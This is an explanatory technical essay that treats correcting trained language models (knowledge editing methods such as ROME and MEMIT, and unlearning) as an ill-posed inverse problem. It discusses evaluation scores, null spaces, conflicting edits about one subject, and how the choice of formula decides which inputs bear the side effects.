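# Correcting specific behaviors in trained networks as an ill-posed inverse problem

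## Changing a network's weights to fix one failure, and what an ill-posed problem is

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. Correcting a trained network means changing its weights to remove one failure, such as a wrong fact, a memorized passage, or a sensitivity to an irrelevant feature of the input, while keeping the rest of its behavior the same. Researchers have worked on this task since about 2020, mostly under the names model editing and knowledge editing. It has the form of an inverse problem, because the engineer specifies an effect (the behavior) and looks for a cause (the weights) that produces it. Many inverse problems are ill-posed, which means that they have no solution, have more than one, or have a solution that changes greatly when the request changes slightly.

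*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces QAEdit, a benchmark built from three public question-answering datasets. One entry is the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", which a language model gets wrong. The model's owner wants the answer to be "Horacio Coppola" and nothing else to change.

Some of these requests have legal backing. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, by the European privacy organization noyb, describes a 2024 complaint by a man whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and argued that correction was impossible. It could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, a later noyb complaint about an invented murder conviction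 is now with Ireland's data protection regulator.

### Layers, keys and values

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

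The feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its width according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second maps it back to its original width. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed interpreting them as a store. In this interpretation, each neuron in the wide middle has a key in the first matrix, which responds to some pattern in the text, and a value in the second, which pushes the prediction towards certain words.

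Their evidence for the keys is good. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows. The link between a key's pattern and its value's prediction was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of its key's strongest passage at most about 3.5% of the time, which is thousands of times better than chance but far below what a lookup table would achieve. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was a word that no value ranked first.

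Editing methods mostly use a coarser version of this reading. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole vector that enters the second matrix as one key $k$, and the whole desired output vector as the value $v$. If $W_0$ is the trained matrix, the layer currently returns $W_0k$, and the residual $r = v - W_0k$ is the difference between the desired and current outputs. A correction is a weight change $\Delta$ such that $(W_0+\Delta)k = v$.

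That much is true by definition, because the layer multiplies $k$ by $W_0$. The claim that one such pair, in one layer, stores Grete Stern's marriage is an empirical hypothesis. Meng and colleagues tested it by adding noise to the subject's name so that GPT-2 XL could no longer recall the fact, then restoring single internal states and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one feed-forward output at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. So the middle feed-forward blocks matter for recalling facts. The experiment is weaker evidence that they are the right place to write new ones, and other parts of the network could still contribute a lot.

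### Three ways to make the correction

Closed-form knowledge editing computes $\Delta$ from a formula. The engineer runs the model on the subject's name to obtain $k$, searches for a $v$ that would make the model give the desired answer, and solves for $\Delta$ by linear algebra, without training the weights. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one fact this way by editing one layer.

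Unlearning aims to remove the influence of part of the training data, called the forget set (such as private records or a copyrighted book), while preserving what the network learned from the rest, called the retain set. In its strictest form, retrain equivalence, the resulting network should behave like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Corrective fine-tuning is ordinary training, resumed briefly on examples of the desired behavior. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, finds $\Delta$ without an explicit theory of where the failure is located. Engineers can also retrain the whole model on repaired data, which *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Caciolai and colleagues, 2023) describes as a common workaround, but this is usually too expensive for large models. Another family of methods avoids the inverse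 problem by leaving the weights unchanged and looking up corrections in an external memory.

With any method, the inputs fall into an edit set, whose outputs should change, and a keep set, whose outputs should stay the same. In the Grete Stern example, the edit set is the question and its rewordings, and the keep set is, in principle, every other possible input. Nobody can list all of those inputs, so every method and test uses a sample of them.

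### How researchers score a correction

Let $f_0$ be the network before the correction and $f_1$ the network after it. With $E$ for the edit prompts and their target answers, $N$ for reworded versions of those prompts, and $O$ for a sample of unrelated prompts, the three standard scores are averages over the respective sets:

$$\text{success}=\Pr_{(x,y)\in E}[f_1(x)=y],\qquad \text{generality}=\Pr_{(x,y)\in N}[f_1(x)=y],\qquad \text{locality}=\Pr_{x\in O}[f_1(x)=f_0(x)].$$

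These three scores follow the definitions in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). Success is also called reliability or efficacy, and locality is also called specificity. In QAEdit, the generality prompt for Grete Stern is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" and the locality prompt is "When was the clock tower built in London?" *ROSE* (2026) applies the same three scores to models that take images as well as text, and *KLOD* (2026) adds a fourth for general capability, an average over tests that include mathematics problems and translation.

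A correction can score very well on one measure by sacrificing another. Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts, each in a separate trial, into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They tested locality, or whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, on neighbors, which are other subjects for which the old answer is still true.

| Method | Success | Generality | Locality (neighbors) |
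|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on the weight change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning inserted every fact but got about nine in ten neighbors wrong. Capping the weight change protected the neighbors, but half of the paraphrases no longer worked. ROME did well on insertion, paraphrases and neighbors, though its locality score was still four points below the unedited model's.

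How informative a locality score is depends on its prompts. On zsRE, an older benchmark of factual questions whose locality prompts are unrelated to the edited subject, Meng and colleagues found that every method they tried on GPT-2 XL scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% with no edit, so the score showed no damage from any method. On prompts about neighboring subjects, fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 78.1% to 40.4%.

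The zsRE questions, from which QAEdit also takes its locality prompts, present a further problem. The formula above compares $f_1$ with $f_0$, but researchers usually compare $f_1$ with an answer from the dataset (for the clock tower, "1859"), whether or not the model ever gave that answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of these questions on an unedited Llama 3 model, and the model's response agreed with the dataset on only about a third of them. The common token-matching score was 40.6% on the questions where model and dataset agreed and 37.6% where they did not. Because this score barely separates the facts a model has from those it lacks, it is a poor way to detect whether an edit destroyed any. Liu and colleagues instead compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which is closer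 to the definition and also detects small shifts.

Published success scores also overstate how well editing works. Most tests use teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and scores only its guess at each next token. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so later errors aren't counted. When Yang and colleagues let edited models write freely and stop by themselves, six methods applied to Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5% success on QAEdit, compared with around 96% in earlier work. A fine-tuning variant reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, while GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights, reached 1.2%. The success column in the table above is lenient in a different way, since it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

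### Forward and inverse problems

*Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (Machida, 2024) distinguishes forward problems, which go from causes to effects, from inverse problems, which go from effects back to causes. In X-ray tomography, a standard example, the cause is the density of the tissue at each point in a slice of the body, and the effect is the weakening of the X-ray beams that cross it. A beam loses intensity in proportion to the density it meets, so the drop in the logarithm of its intensity along a line gives the total density along that line. The forward problem is to compute these readings from a known density by adding it up along each line. The radiologist has to solve the inverse problem of recovering the density from the readings.

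*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) uses a forward map $F$ that takes an unknown $x$ to data $y = F(x)$. The inverse problem is to find an $x$ that corresponds to a given $y$. For a network, $x$ is the weights, $F$ maps them to the outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and $y$ is the list of outputs the engineer wants.

A problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions, which *Methods of Solving Ill-Posed Problems* (2012) traces to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902:

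1. Existence: for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $F(x) = y$.
2. Uniqueness: no two different $x$ give the same $y$.
3. Stability: $x$ depends continuously on $y$, so that a small enough change in the data changes the answer only a little.

A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that doesn't depend continuously on the data. In tomography, noise can make the readings contradict each other, so that no density fits them all exactly. With too few beam directions, many densities fit equally well. People who work on physical inverse problems often assume a solution exists, as Machida notes, because some real body produced the readings. An engineer who lists the outputs they want from a network can't assume this, because no network has yet produced them.

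Stability is the least intuitive of the three, and Machida illustrates it with a numerical example. Contaminated water flows into a full tank at an unknown rate and concentration. An observer measures the relative increase in the tank's contamination from its initial level, $A_1$ after one day and $A_2$ after two. If $x$ is the relative amount by which the inflow's concentration exceeds the tank's initial concentration, then $x = A_1^2/(2A_1 - A_2)$. The true values $A_1 = 0.079205$ and $A_2 = 0.15684$ give $x = 4$. Measurements of 0.0791 and 0.158, both off by less than 1%, give $x = 31$. The result changes so much because the denominator is a difference between two nearly equal numbers, and the small errors reduce it from about 0.0016 to 0.0002.

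### Singular values and the condition number

When the forward map is linear, so that $F(x) = Ax$ for a matrix $A$, the singular value decomposition shows where all three conditions can fail. Every matrix acts by splitting its input into components along certain perpendicular directions $q_i$, stretching each component by a factor $\sigma_i \geq 0$, and laying the results out along another set of perpendicular directions $p_i$:

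$$Ax=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(q_i\cdot x)\,p_i .$$

The factors $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. If the data has a component outside the span of the stretched directions, no exact solution exists. The directions with $\sigma_i = 0$ span the null space, and adding them to a solution doesn't change the output. In tomography, a density pattern that sums to zero along every measured line is in the null space.

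Stability depends on the directions whose singular values are small but not zero. Recovering $x$ requires dividing by $\sigma_i$, so an error of size $\delta$ in the data along $p_i$ becomes an error of size $\delta/\sigma_i$ in the answer. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, measures how much the relative error can grow. If the largest is 100 and the smallest 0.01, the condition number is 10,000, and an error of one part in 10,000 in the data can produce an error as large as the answer itself.

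A linear problem with finitely many unknowns cannot violate Hadamard's third condition once one chooses the smallest of the best-fitting solutions because, as Melnyk and Neumayer point out, true discontinuity in linear problems requires infinitely many dimensions. A weight matrix has finitely many entries, so an unstable correction to a single matrix is more accurately called ill-conditioned, and the useful question is how large the condition number is. Ren and colleagues collected hidden vectors from seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stacked them into a matrix for each layer, and found condition numbers between about 4 million and 128 million. Rounding in single-precision arithmetic blurs ratios above roughly 17 million, so the exact figures may partly reflect the computation, but there is much less doubt that some directions carry far less signal than others.

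Regularization makes the solution unique and stable by adding a preference or constraint, such as keeping the weight change small even if the output then misses its target slightly. This introduces bias, because the solution now depends on the preference as well as on the data.

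## Writing a weight correction as an inverse problem

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a network, $\theta_0$ for their trained values, and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. An engineer who wants a correction is looking for a $\theta$ that satisfies two groups of equations:

$$f_\theta(x)=y_x\ \text{ for } x \text{ in the edit set},\qquad f_\theta(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)\ \text{ for } x \text{ in the keep set}.$$

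If $F$ maps the weights $\theta$ to these outputs and $y$ lists the targets, the request is to solve $F(\theta)=y$ for $\theta$, which is literally an inverse problem. This formulation doesn't help much yet, because $F$ is nonlinear and there are billions of unknowns. Editing methods simplify the problem in two ways, and each simplification changes what counts as a solution.

### From the whole network to one matrix

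If the weight change $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$ is small, the outputs change roughly in proportion to it:

$$F(\theta_0+\delta)\approx F(\theta_0)+J\delta .$$

The Jacobian $J$ has one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Setting the right-hand side equal to $y$ gives the linear system $J\delta=r$, where $r=y-F(\theta_0)$ is the wanted outputs minus the present ones. On the keep set this difference is zero. The system is an approximation, and in a smooth network its error grows roughly with the square of the size of $\delta$.

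Some methods use this system directly. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) uses it to reduce the error left after ordinary training, for example in networks that solve physical equations. *HypoLoop* (2026), a method for revising weight edits in response to scientific feedback, minimizes the sum of the linearized gap, a penalty on the size of the weight change, and a penalty on changes to a set of reference predictions. The size penalty guarantees a single best weight change.

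Most knowledge editors simplify further by freezing every weight except one matrix $W_0$, the second matrix of a feed-forward block. If the columns of $K_0$ are keys sampled from the keep set, the request becomes

$$(W_0+\Delta)k=v,\qquad (W_0+\Delta)K_0\approx W_0K_0,$$

or equivalently $\Delta k=r$ and $\Delta K_0\approx 0$. These equations are exactly linear in $\Delta$, however large the change. The residual $r=v-W_0k$ has a different meaning, though: it is now a gap in one layer's output, and no longer a gap in the text.

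*CrispEdit* (2026) proves a connection between the two forms. If only this matrix changes and $\Delta K_0=0$ exactly, then $J\delta=0$ on the keep inputs, where $\delta$ is $\Delta$ flattened into a vector. This is because the matrix affects the output only through its products with incoming keys, and those products stay the same. The outputs also stay the same, as long as $K_0$ includes the keys of every token in those inputs. The converse is false because later layers can cancel or be unaffected by a change in this layer's output, so the one-layer condition rules out some harmless weight changes.

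The constraint uses $\approx$ because an edit often can't satisfy $\Delta K_0=0$ exactly and still hit its target. If $k$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $K_0$, then $\Delta K_0=0$ forces $\Delta k=0$, and the layer's output for the edited fact can't change. Once the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, every possible $k$ is such a sum, so any edit that hits the target must change some outputs on the keep set.

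### Two inversions in a row

The equation $\Delta k=r$ assumes a value $v$ is already known, but the engineer's request specifies a piece of text. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) describes how ROME and its successors handle this with two successive optimizations, each an inverse problem with its own unknown.

In the first, the unknown is $v$, and the forward map is the part of the network that turns the edited layer's output into text. Gradient descent on $v$ minimizes the average of $-\log P(\text{answer})$ over copies of the prompt with different random text in front, so that $v$ works in more than one context.

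In the second, the unknown is $\Delta$. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that inserts many facts in one batch, minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_i\|\Delta k_0^i\|^2+\sum_j\|(W_0+\Delta)k_j-v_j\|^2,$$

where the $k_0^i$ are keys to preserve, the pairs $(k_j,v_j)$ are the edits, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. ROME requires its one edit to hold exactly. Both problems have closed-form solutions, so this step needs no gradient descent.

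The first inversion is itself ill-posed. The loss $-\log P$ reaches zero only when the answer has probability 1, which a language model never quite assigns, so without further terms there is no best $v$ and the result depends on when the search stops. Gupta and colleagues found that three unedited models recalled facts with an average probability of 39% to 52%, compared with 65% to 99% for edited facts, depending on the method and model. They then stopped the search as soon as the answer became the most probable next token. Stopping early raised the edit score from 73% to 88% after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, a later method of the same family. *SUIT* (2025) adds two penalties to the first step, one on the size of the change and one on altered predictions about the edited subject.

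The value $v$ is not unique either. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, added random noise to the values found for 200 edits and measured how large the noise could get before the model stopped reliably giving the new answer. For isolated facts the average was about 93, in the units of the layer's output, so a region of values around each $v$ would also have worked.

The second step inserts the value $v$ into the weights whether or not it is a good one. For a single edit the closed-form solution is $\Delta=ru^\top$, where the vector $u$ depends only on the keys, so an error $e$ in $v$ adds $eu^\top$ to the weight change. MEMIT adds another source of error because it computes one residual at the last layer it edits and assigns shares of it to the earlier layers. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) derives an upper bound on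 the resulting error in an earlier layer's weights that grows with that layer's distance from the last one. The "exact" weight change in this bound is itself computed, from a residual at the earlier layer, so the theorem bounds the difference between two computed weight changes rather than the distance from a true solution.

*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) gives a condition under which spreading is at least not counterproductive. Let $J_{l\to L}$ be the Jacobian from layer $l$ to the last edited layer $L$. If its symmetric part is positive definite, meaning $r^\top J_{l\to L}\,r>0$ for every nonzero $r$, then pushing layer $l$ along the residual never moves layer $L$ in the opposite direction. The paper proves this implication but assumes positive definiteness, arguing that training favors smooth and stable maps. That argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't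 guarantee it for a particular model.

### When no weight change can satisfy the request

Suppose an engineer wants to correct two facts about one person, and both edits have the same key $k$ but need different values $v_1$ and $v_2$. The equations $(W_0+\Delta)k=v_1$ and $(W_0+\Delta)k=v_2$ contradict each other, since a matrix of any size returns one output for one input. If we ignore the keep set, the least-squares solution outputs the average $(v_1+v_2)/2$, which may produce neither answer.

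This happens all the time, because editors read the key at the last token of the subject's name. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the vector at that token can't depend on anything that comes later. "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" therefore give identical keys at "Smith".

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested the consequences with 100 facts. In one version every fact was about John Smith, and in the other each was about a different person, with the relations and answers unchanged. MEMIT's success on the John Smith facts dropped sharply with a batch of only two and was below 50% by ten. With different people, batch size made almost no difference. The success rates for batches of 100 were:

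| Model | MEMIT, different people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person | Fine-tuning, different people | Fine-tuning, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-J-6B | 100% | 27% | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% | 23% | 28% |

Fine-tuning often performed poorly, but about equally poorly on both versions. This is evidence that the contradiction comes from the one-layer formulation and not from the original request. The two prompts differ after the name, and a network can use that difference in many other places. Unedited models can usually recall more than one fact about a person they have learned about.

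MEMIT-Merge, the fix Dong and colleagues propose, changes the first inversion to search for a single $v$ that makes the model give all the desired answers about John Smith. The second inversion then no longer receives contradictory targets, so the contradiction arose partly from choosing $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately. But there is a limit to how many facts one vector can encode, and with 100 facts about one person, the merged value still failed on 29% to 49% of them.

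Keys that are close but not identical cause a milder version of the problem. Subtracting one edit's equation from the other gives $\Delta(k_1-k_2)=r_1-r_2$, and therefore

$$\|\Delta\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|r_1-r_2\|}{\|k_1-k_2\|},$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest singular value of $\Delta$. An exact solution exists, but the closer the keys, the larger it has to be, and a method that penalizes large changes will miss its targets instead. Dong and colleagues could vary the distance by changing the word order. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes before the name, so it can influence the key. The average distance between keys rose from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 for different people. Across batches with distances of roughly 0, 10 and 25, success was lower where the keys were closer.

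The conflict also occurs when edits are applied one at a time. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that a later edit about the same subject lowered the score of the first. They explain that earlier tests missed this because CounterFact, the usual benchmark of false facts, averages 1.1 facts per subject. Their own benchmark averages 4.9.

A merged value that works on the edited prompts can still be fragile. When Liu, Si and colleagues repeated their noise test on merged values, the tolerable noise fell from about 93 to 23. Rephrasing the prompts as questions or instructions moved the layer's output by 26 on average, which is more than that limit, and they conclude that this explains why such edits fail on rephrased prompts. The comparison is suggestive, but both figures are averages, so only some edits will fail when the prompt is reworded. The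 limit was also measured with random noise, whereas rewording shifts the output in particular directions.

This differs from the failure of existence that *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) attributes to noisy data. Better instruments reduce noise, but $v_1$ and $v_2$ remain unequal however precisely they are computed.

### Earlier uses of the frame

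Few researchers have explicitly described corrections to language models as inverse problems. Verma, Wu and colleagues (2025) do so for unlearning in *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems*, but with a different unknown. They use two forward processes. The first maps training ingredients, such as data, architecture and training procedure, to a trained model. The second maps that model, along with prompts and other choices made at the time of use, to a task score.

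Verma and colleagues treat verifying unlearning as inverting the first process: given a model, decide whether the deleted data was among its ingredients. Unlearning itself inverts the combined process, since the engineer specifies scores, such as little knowledge of weapons and undiminished performance elsewhere, and looks for ingredients or prompts that achieve them. The weights are an intermediate product in both cases. They acknowledge that many of these maps are many-to-one, which can make the inverse ill-posed, and leave the problem to future work. In their discussion of verification, for example, several newspapers report the same event and only one withdraws its articles, so a model trained without those articles may look much like one trained with them.

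Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, come closer to the formulation here, though they call it constrained optimization. They require the model's output distribution to be within one tolerance of a target on inputs that should change, and within another tolerance of the old distribution on inputs that shouldn't. In practice they minimize a sum of three penalties, one for each constraint and one on the overall weight change. Editing and unlearning then differ only in the target, which is a corrected fact for editing and a neutral distribution for unlearning.

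Across 13 models, Luo and colleagues found that editing tended to spill over into related facts, while unlearning often didn't spread far enough. This contrast is weaker evidence about the two tasks than it seems, because they tested only one method of each kind. Their unlearning runs also steered the model towards a replacement fact, so the target was not neutral as their own theory defines it.

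### Is an edit design or inference?

The main objection to treating a weight correction as an inverse problem is that no hidden set of weights generated the desired answer, whereas a patient's real density produces a scanner's readings. When Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call learning human preferences from data an inverse problem, they assume that people's preferences generated the choices. The engineer chose the answer "Horacio Coppola" as a target, so the edit looks more like design than measurement.

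The objection fails as a matter of terminology. Rukolaine's *Ill-posedness of inverse problems* cites a standard definition that covers causes of "a desired or an observed effect", and the University of Waterloo's *Inverse Problems* counts both parameter estimation and inverse design. The Waterloo page adds that a designer can easily ask for an outcome that no system could produce, or one that several would produce equally well. If editing belongs with design, we would expect the key conflicts.

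Rukolaine also argues that instability affects design as much as measurement. In his example, a hot plate radiates heat onto a cold plate parallel to it, and the task is to calculate the radiation leaving the hot plate from the heat reaching the cold one. A ripple in the incoming heat with three cycles per gap width changes the answer by about 28 million times the ripple's size. This happens whether the incoming heat was measured or prescribed, because the equation is the same.

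Unlike a designer whose plate delivers the right heat, an editor has reason to care that a very different solution would have worked too, because the corrected weights will also process inputs outside the edit set and the sampled keep set. Two weight changes can agree on every input in those sets and differ badly on others. Instability in the weights therefore matters for editing even if neither change is the true one.

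Results that depend only on the forward map therefore carry over directly to a single layer, because they are theorems about matrices. If $\Delta K_0=0$, the layer returns its old outputs on those keys whether or not a true $\Delta$ exists. The condition number is also defined without reference to a true solution. The analysis by Ren and colleagues of how disturbances grow in directions with small singular values doesn't require one either, since it compares a disturbance with the signal already present in that direction.

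Convergence results are different. Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, give the usual definition. Let $x$ be the true solution, $y_\varepsilon$ any data within $\varepsilon$ of $F(x)$, and $R$ the method that computes an answer. Then $R$ is a regularizing algorithm if

$$\sup_{\|F(x)-y_\varepsilon\|\le\varepsilon}\|x-R(y_\varepsilon,\varepsilon)\|\ \to\ 0\quad\text{as } \varepsilon\to 0 .$$

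The formula includes both the true solution and the error level $\varepsilon$. By a result known as Bakushinsky's veto, no method that ignores $\varepsilon$ can satisfy this definition for an unstable problem. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) uses this kind of convergence to justify regularization, because it shows that the computed answer approaches the original. In an edit, the value $v$ isn't a noisy reading of some correct value, so there is no $\varepsilon$ from which to set the regularization strength and no true solution against which to bound the error.

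One can make the theorems apply again by defining one weight change as the true one, for example the smallest that meets the request. But convergence to the smallest change is not evidence that the engineer should want it.

It might be better to define the right behavior without specifying the weights. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, explain why this is hard. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could then treat both as American, both as Canadian, or both as coming from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which. Even rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ. To create a reference for correct edits, Hase and colleagues generated an artificial corpus from Wikidata, trained a language model on it from scratch, and fitted an idealized Bayesian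 reasoner to the same text. The reasoner's updated probabilities serve as the correct answer for each edit, and the edited language models' probabilities consistently differed from them. This defines a true solution to the editing problem in terms of outputs, but only in an artificial setting small enough for that solution to be computed.

Unlearning under retrain equivalence is the exception because it has a reference outside the laboratory, the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Strictly, this is a range of models, since random choices in training lead to different final weights. The reference still makes statements about error meaningful, which a neutral target like the one in *KnowledgeSmith* does not. However, the engineer can't get outputs from the retrained model without training it, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

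## Non-uniqueness: many weight changes make the same correction

An edit whose equations don't contradict each other has an exact solution, and in practice it has a vast number of them. Suppose $\Delta$ fits an edit, so that $\Delta k=r$, and let $N$ be any matrix of the same shape with $Nk=0$. Then

$$(\Delta+N)k=\Delta k+Nk=r,$$

so $\Delta+N$ fits the edit too. Conversely, if two weight changes both fit, their difference sends $k$ to zero. The solutions are therefore any one solution plus everything in the null space. This is the standard null-space argument about linear inverse problems, and for a single layer it is an identity.

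In GPT-J, a key has 16,384 entries and a value has 4,096, so the second feed-forward matrix in each of the 28 layers contains about 67.1 million weights. The condition $Nk=0$ requires each of the 4,096 rows of $N$ to be perpendicular to $k$, which removes one dimension per row. One edit therefore fixes 4,096 dimensions and leaves 67,104,768 free, or 99.994% of the total. A batch of 10,000 edits to one layer with linearly independent keys would still leave about 26 million free.

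Most of these solutions are bad edits, because $N$ can be arbitrarily large and changes the layer's output for any key that it doesn't map to zero. But the layer returns the same vector for $k$ under all of them, so the engineer needs a criterion beyond the edit equation to choose one.

### Two criteria and the formulas they give

One obvious criterion is to change the weights as little as possible, measuring size by the sum of squared entries, $\|\Delta\|_F^2$. The answer is

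$$\Delta=\frac{rk^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

The weight change $\Delta=rk^\top/\|k\|^2$ fits the edit because $\Delta k=r$. Any other solution has the form $\Delta+N$ with $Nk=0$. The entrywise inner product of $rk^\top$ and $N$ is $r^\top Nk=0$, so $\Delta$ and $N$ are perpendicular and $\|\Delta+N\|_F^2=\|\Delta\|_F^2+\|N\|_F^2$. Any nonzero $N$ therefore makes the change larger.

ROME instead tries to disturb the sampled keys $K_0$ as little as possible. It minimizes $\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2$, which equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$ with $C=K_0K_0^\top$, subject to $\Delta k=r$. With a vector $\mu$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the constraint, the function to make stationary is

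$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)-\mu^\top(\Delta k-r).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C=\mu k^\top$, so $\Delta=\mu(C^{-1}k)^\top$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\mu=r/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$, and therefore

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The derivation requires $C$ to be invertible, so the sample must contain as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text and also assume that $W_0$ is the best least-squares fit to the pairs the layer stores. This assumption isn't needed if the goal is only to preserve the layer's current outputs, since $W_0$ fits those exactly.

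Researchers still start from this constrained problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, put one weight on fitting the edits and another on preserving old outputs. Raising the first towards infinity gives ROME's exact fit. Raising the second confines the change to the null space of the sampled keys, as AlphaEdit does.

Both formulas have the form $\Delta=ru^\top$ with $u^\top k=1$, so any other key $k'$ receives some multiple of the same residual:

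$$\text{smallest change: }\ \Delta k'=\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}\,r,\qquad\text{ROME: }\ \Delta k'=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}\,r .$$

If $r$ pushes the model towards "Horacio Coppola", an unrelated input gets a fraction of that push. The two formulas differ in how large that fraction is for each input.

### Who bears the side effects

Suppose the keys have three entries, with $C=\operatorname{diag}(100,1,0.01)$ and $k=(1,1,1)$. The sampled keys often have large components along the first axis and almost never along the third. For the smallest change, $u=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. For ROME, $C^{-1}k=(0.01,1,100)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k=101.01$, so $u\approx(0.0001,0.0099,0.99)$. The squared disturbance, summed over the sampled keys, is $\|r\|^2\,u^\top Cu$.

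| Effect | Smallest change | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change | $0.58\,\lVert r\rVert$ | $0.99\,\lVert r\rVert$ |
| Summed squared disturbance over sampled keys | $11.2\,\lVert r\rVert^2$ | $0.0099\,\lVert r\rVert^2$ |
| Shift of a unit input along the common axis | $0.33\,r$ | $0.0001\,r$ |
| Shift of a unit input along the middle axis | $0.33\,r$ | $0.0099\,r$ |
| Shift of a unit input along the rare axis | $0.33\,r$ | $0.99\,r$ |

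ROME reduces the total disturbance by a factor of about 1,100 by tying the edit to the part of $k$ that other keys seldom share. This is often sensible, since whatever distinguishes Grete Stern from other people should trigger the new answer. But the edit also pushes any other input with a large component along the rare axis toward the new answer, and an input that lies along that axis receives almost the entire edit.

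The sample contains no such inputs. The squared third components of its keys sum to only 0.01, so no key has a third component larger than 0.1. The damage falls on inputs the sample doesn't represent, which for a sample of Wikipedia text might include computer code or informal conversation. A locality test that draws its prompts from similar text would miss the damage.

The smallest change minimizes the worst-case shift over all possible inputs of a given length, whereas ROME minimizes the average shift over a sample of inputs. Every solution must shift the output for $k$ by $r$, so its largest shift over all inputs of unit length is at least $\|r\|/\|k\|$, and the smallest change attains this minimum. The choice of solution determines which inputs are subject to side effects, and the edit request does not specify which those should be.

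The condition number $\kappa$ of $C$ limits how far the two criteria can diverge. By Kantorovich's inequality, ROME's total disturbance is smaller by a factor of at most $(\kappa+1)^2/4\kappa$, which is about 2,500 for this example's $\kappa=10{,}000$. If all directions are equally common, $\kappa=1$ and the formulas coincide. Ren and colleagues measured condition numbers in the millions in Llama, so the choice can probably matter much more in a real layer than it does here.

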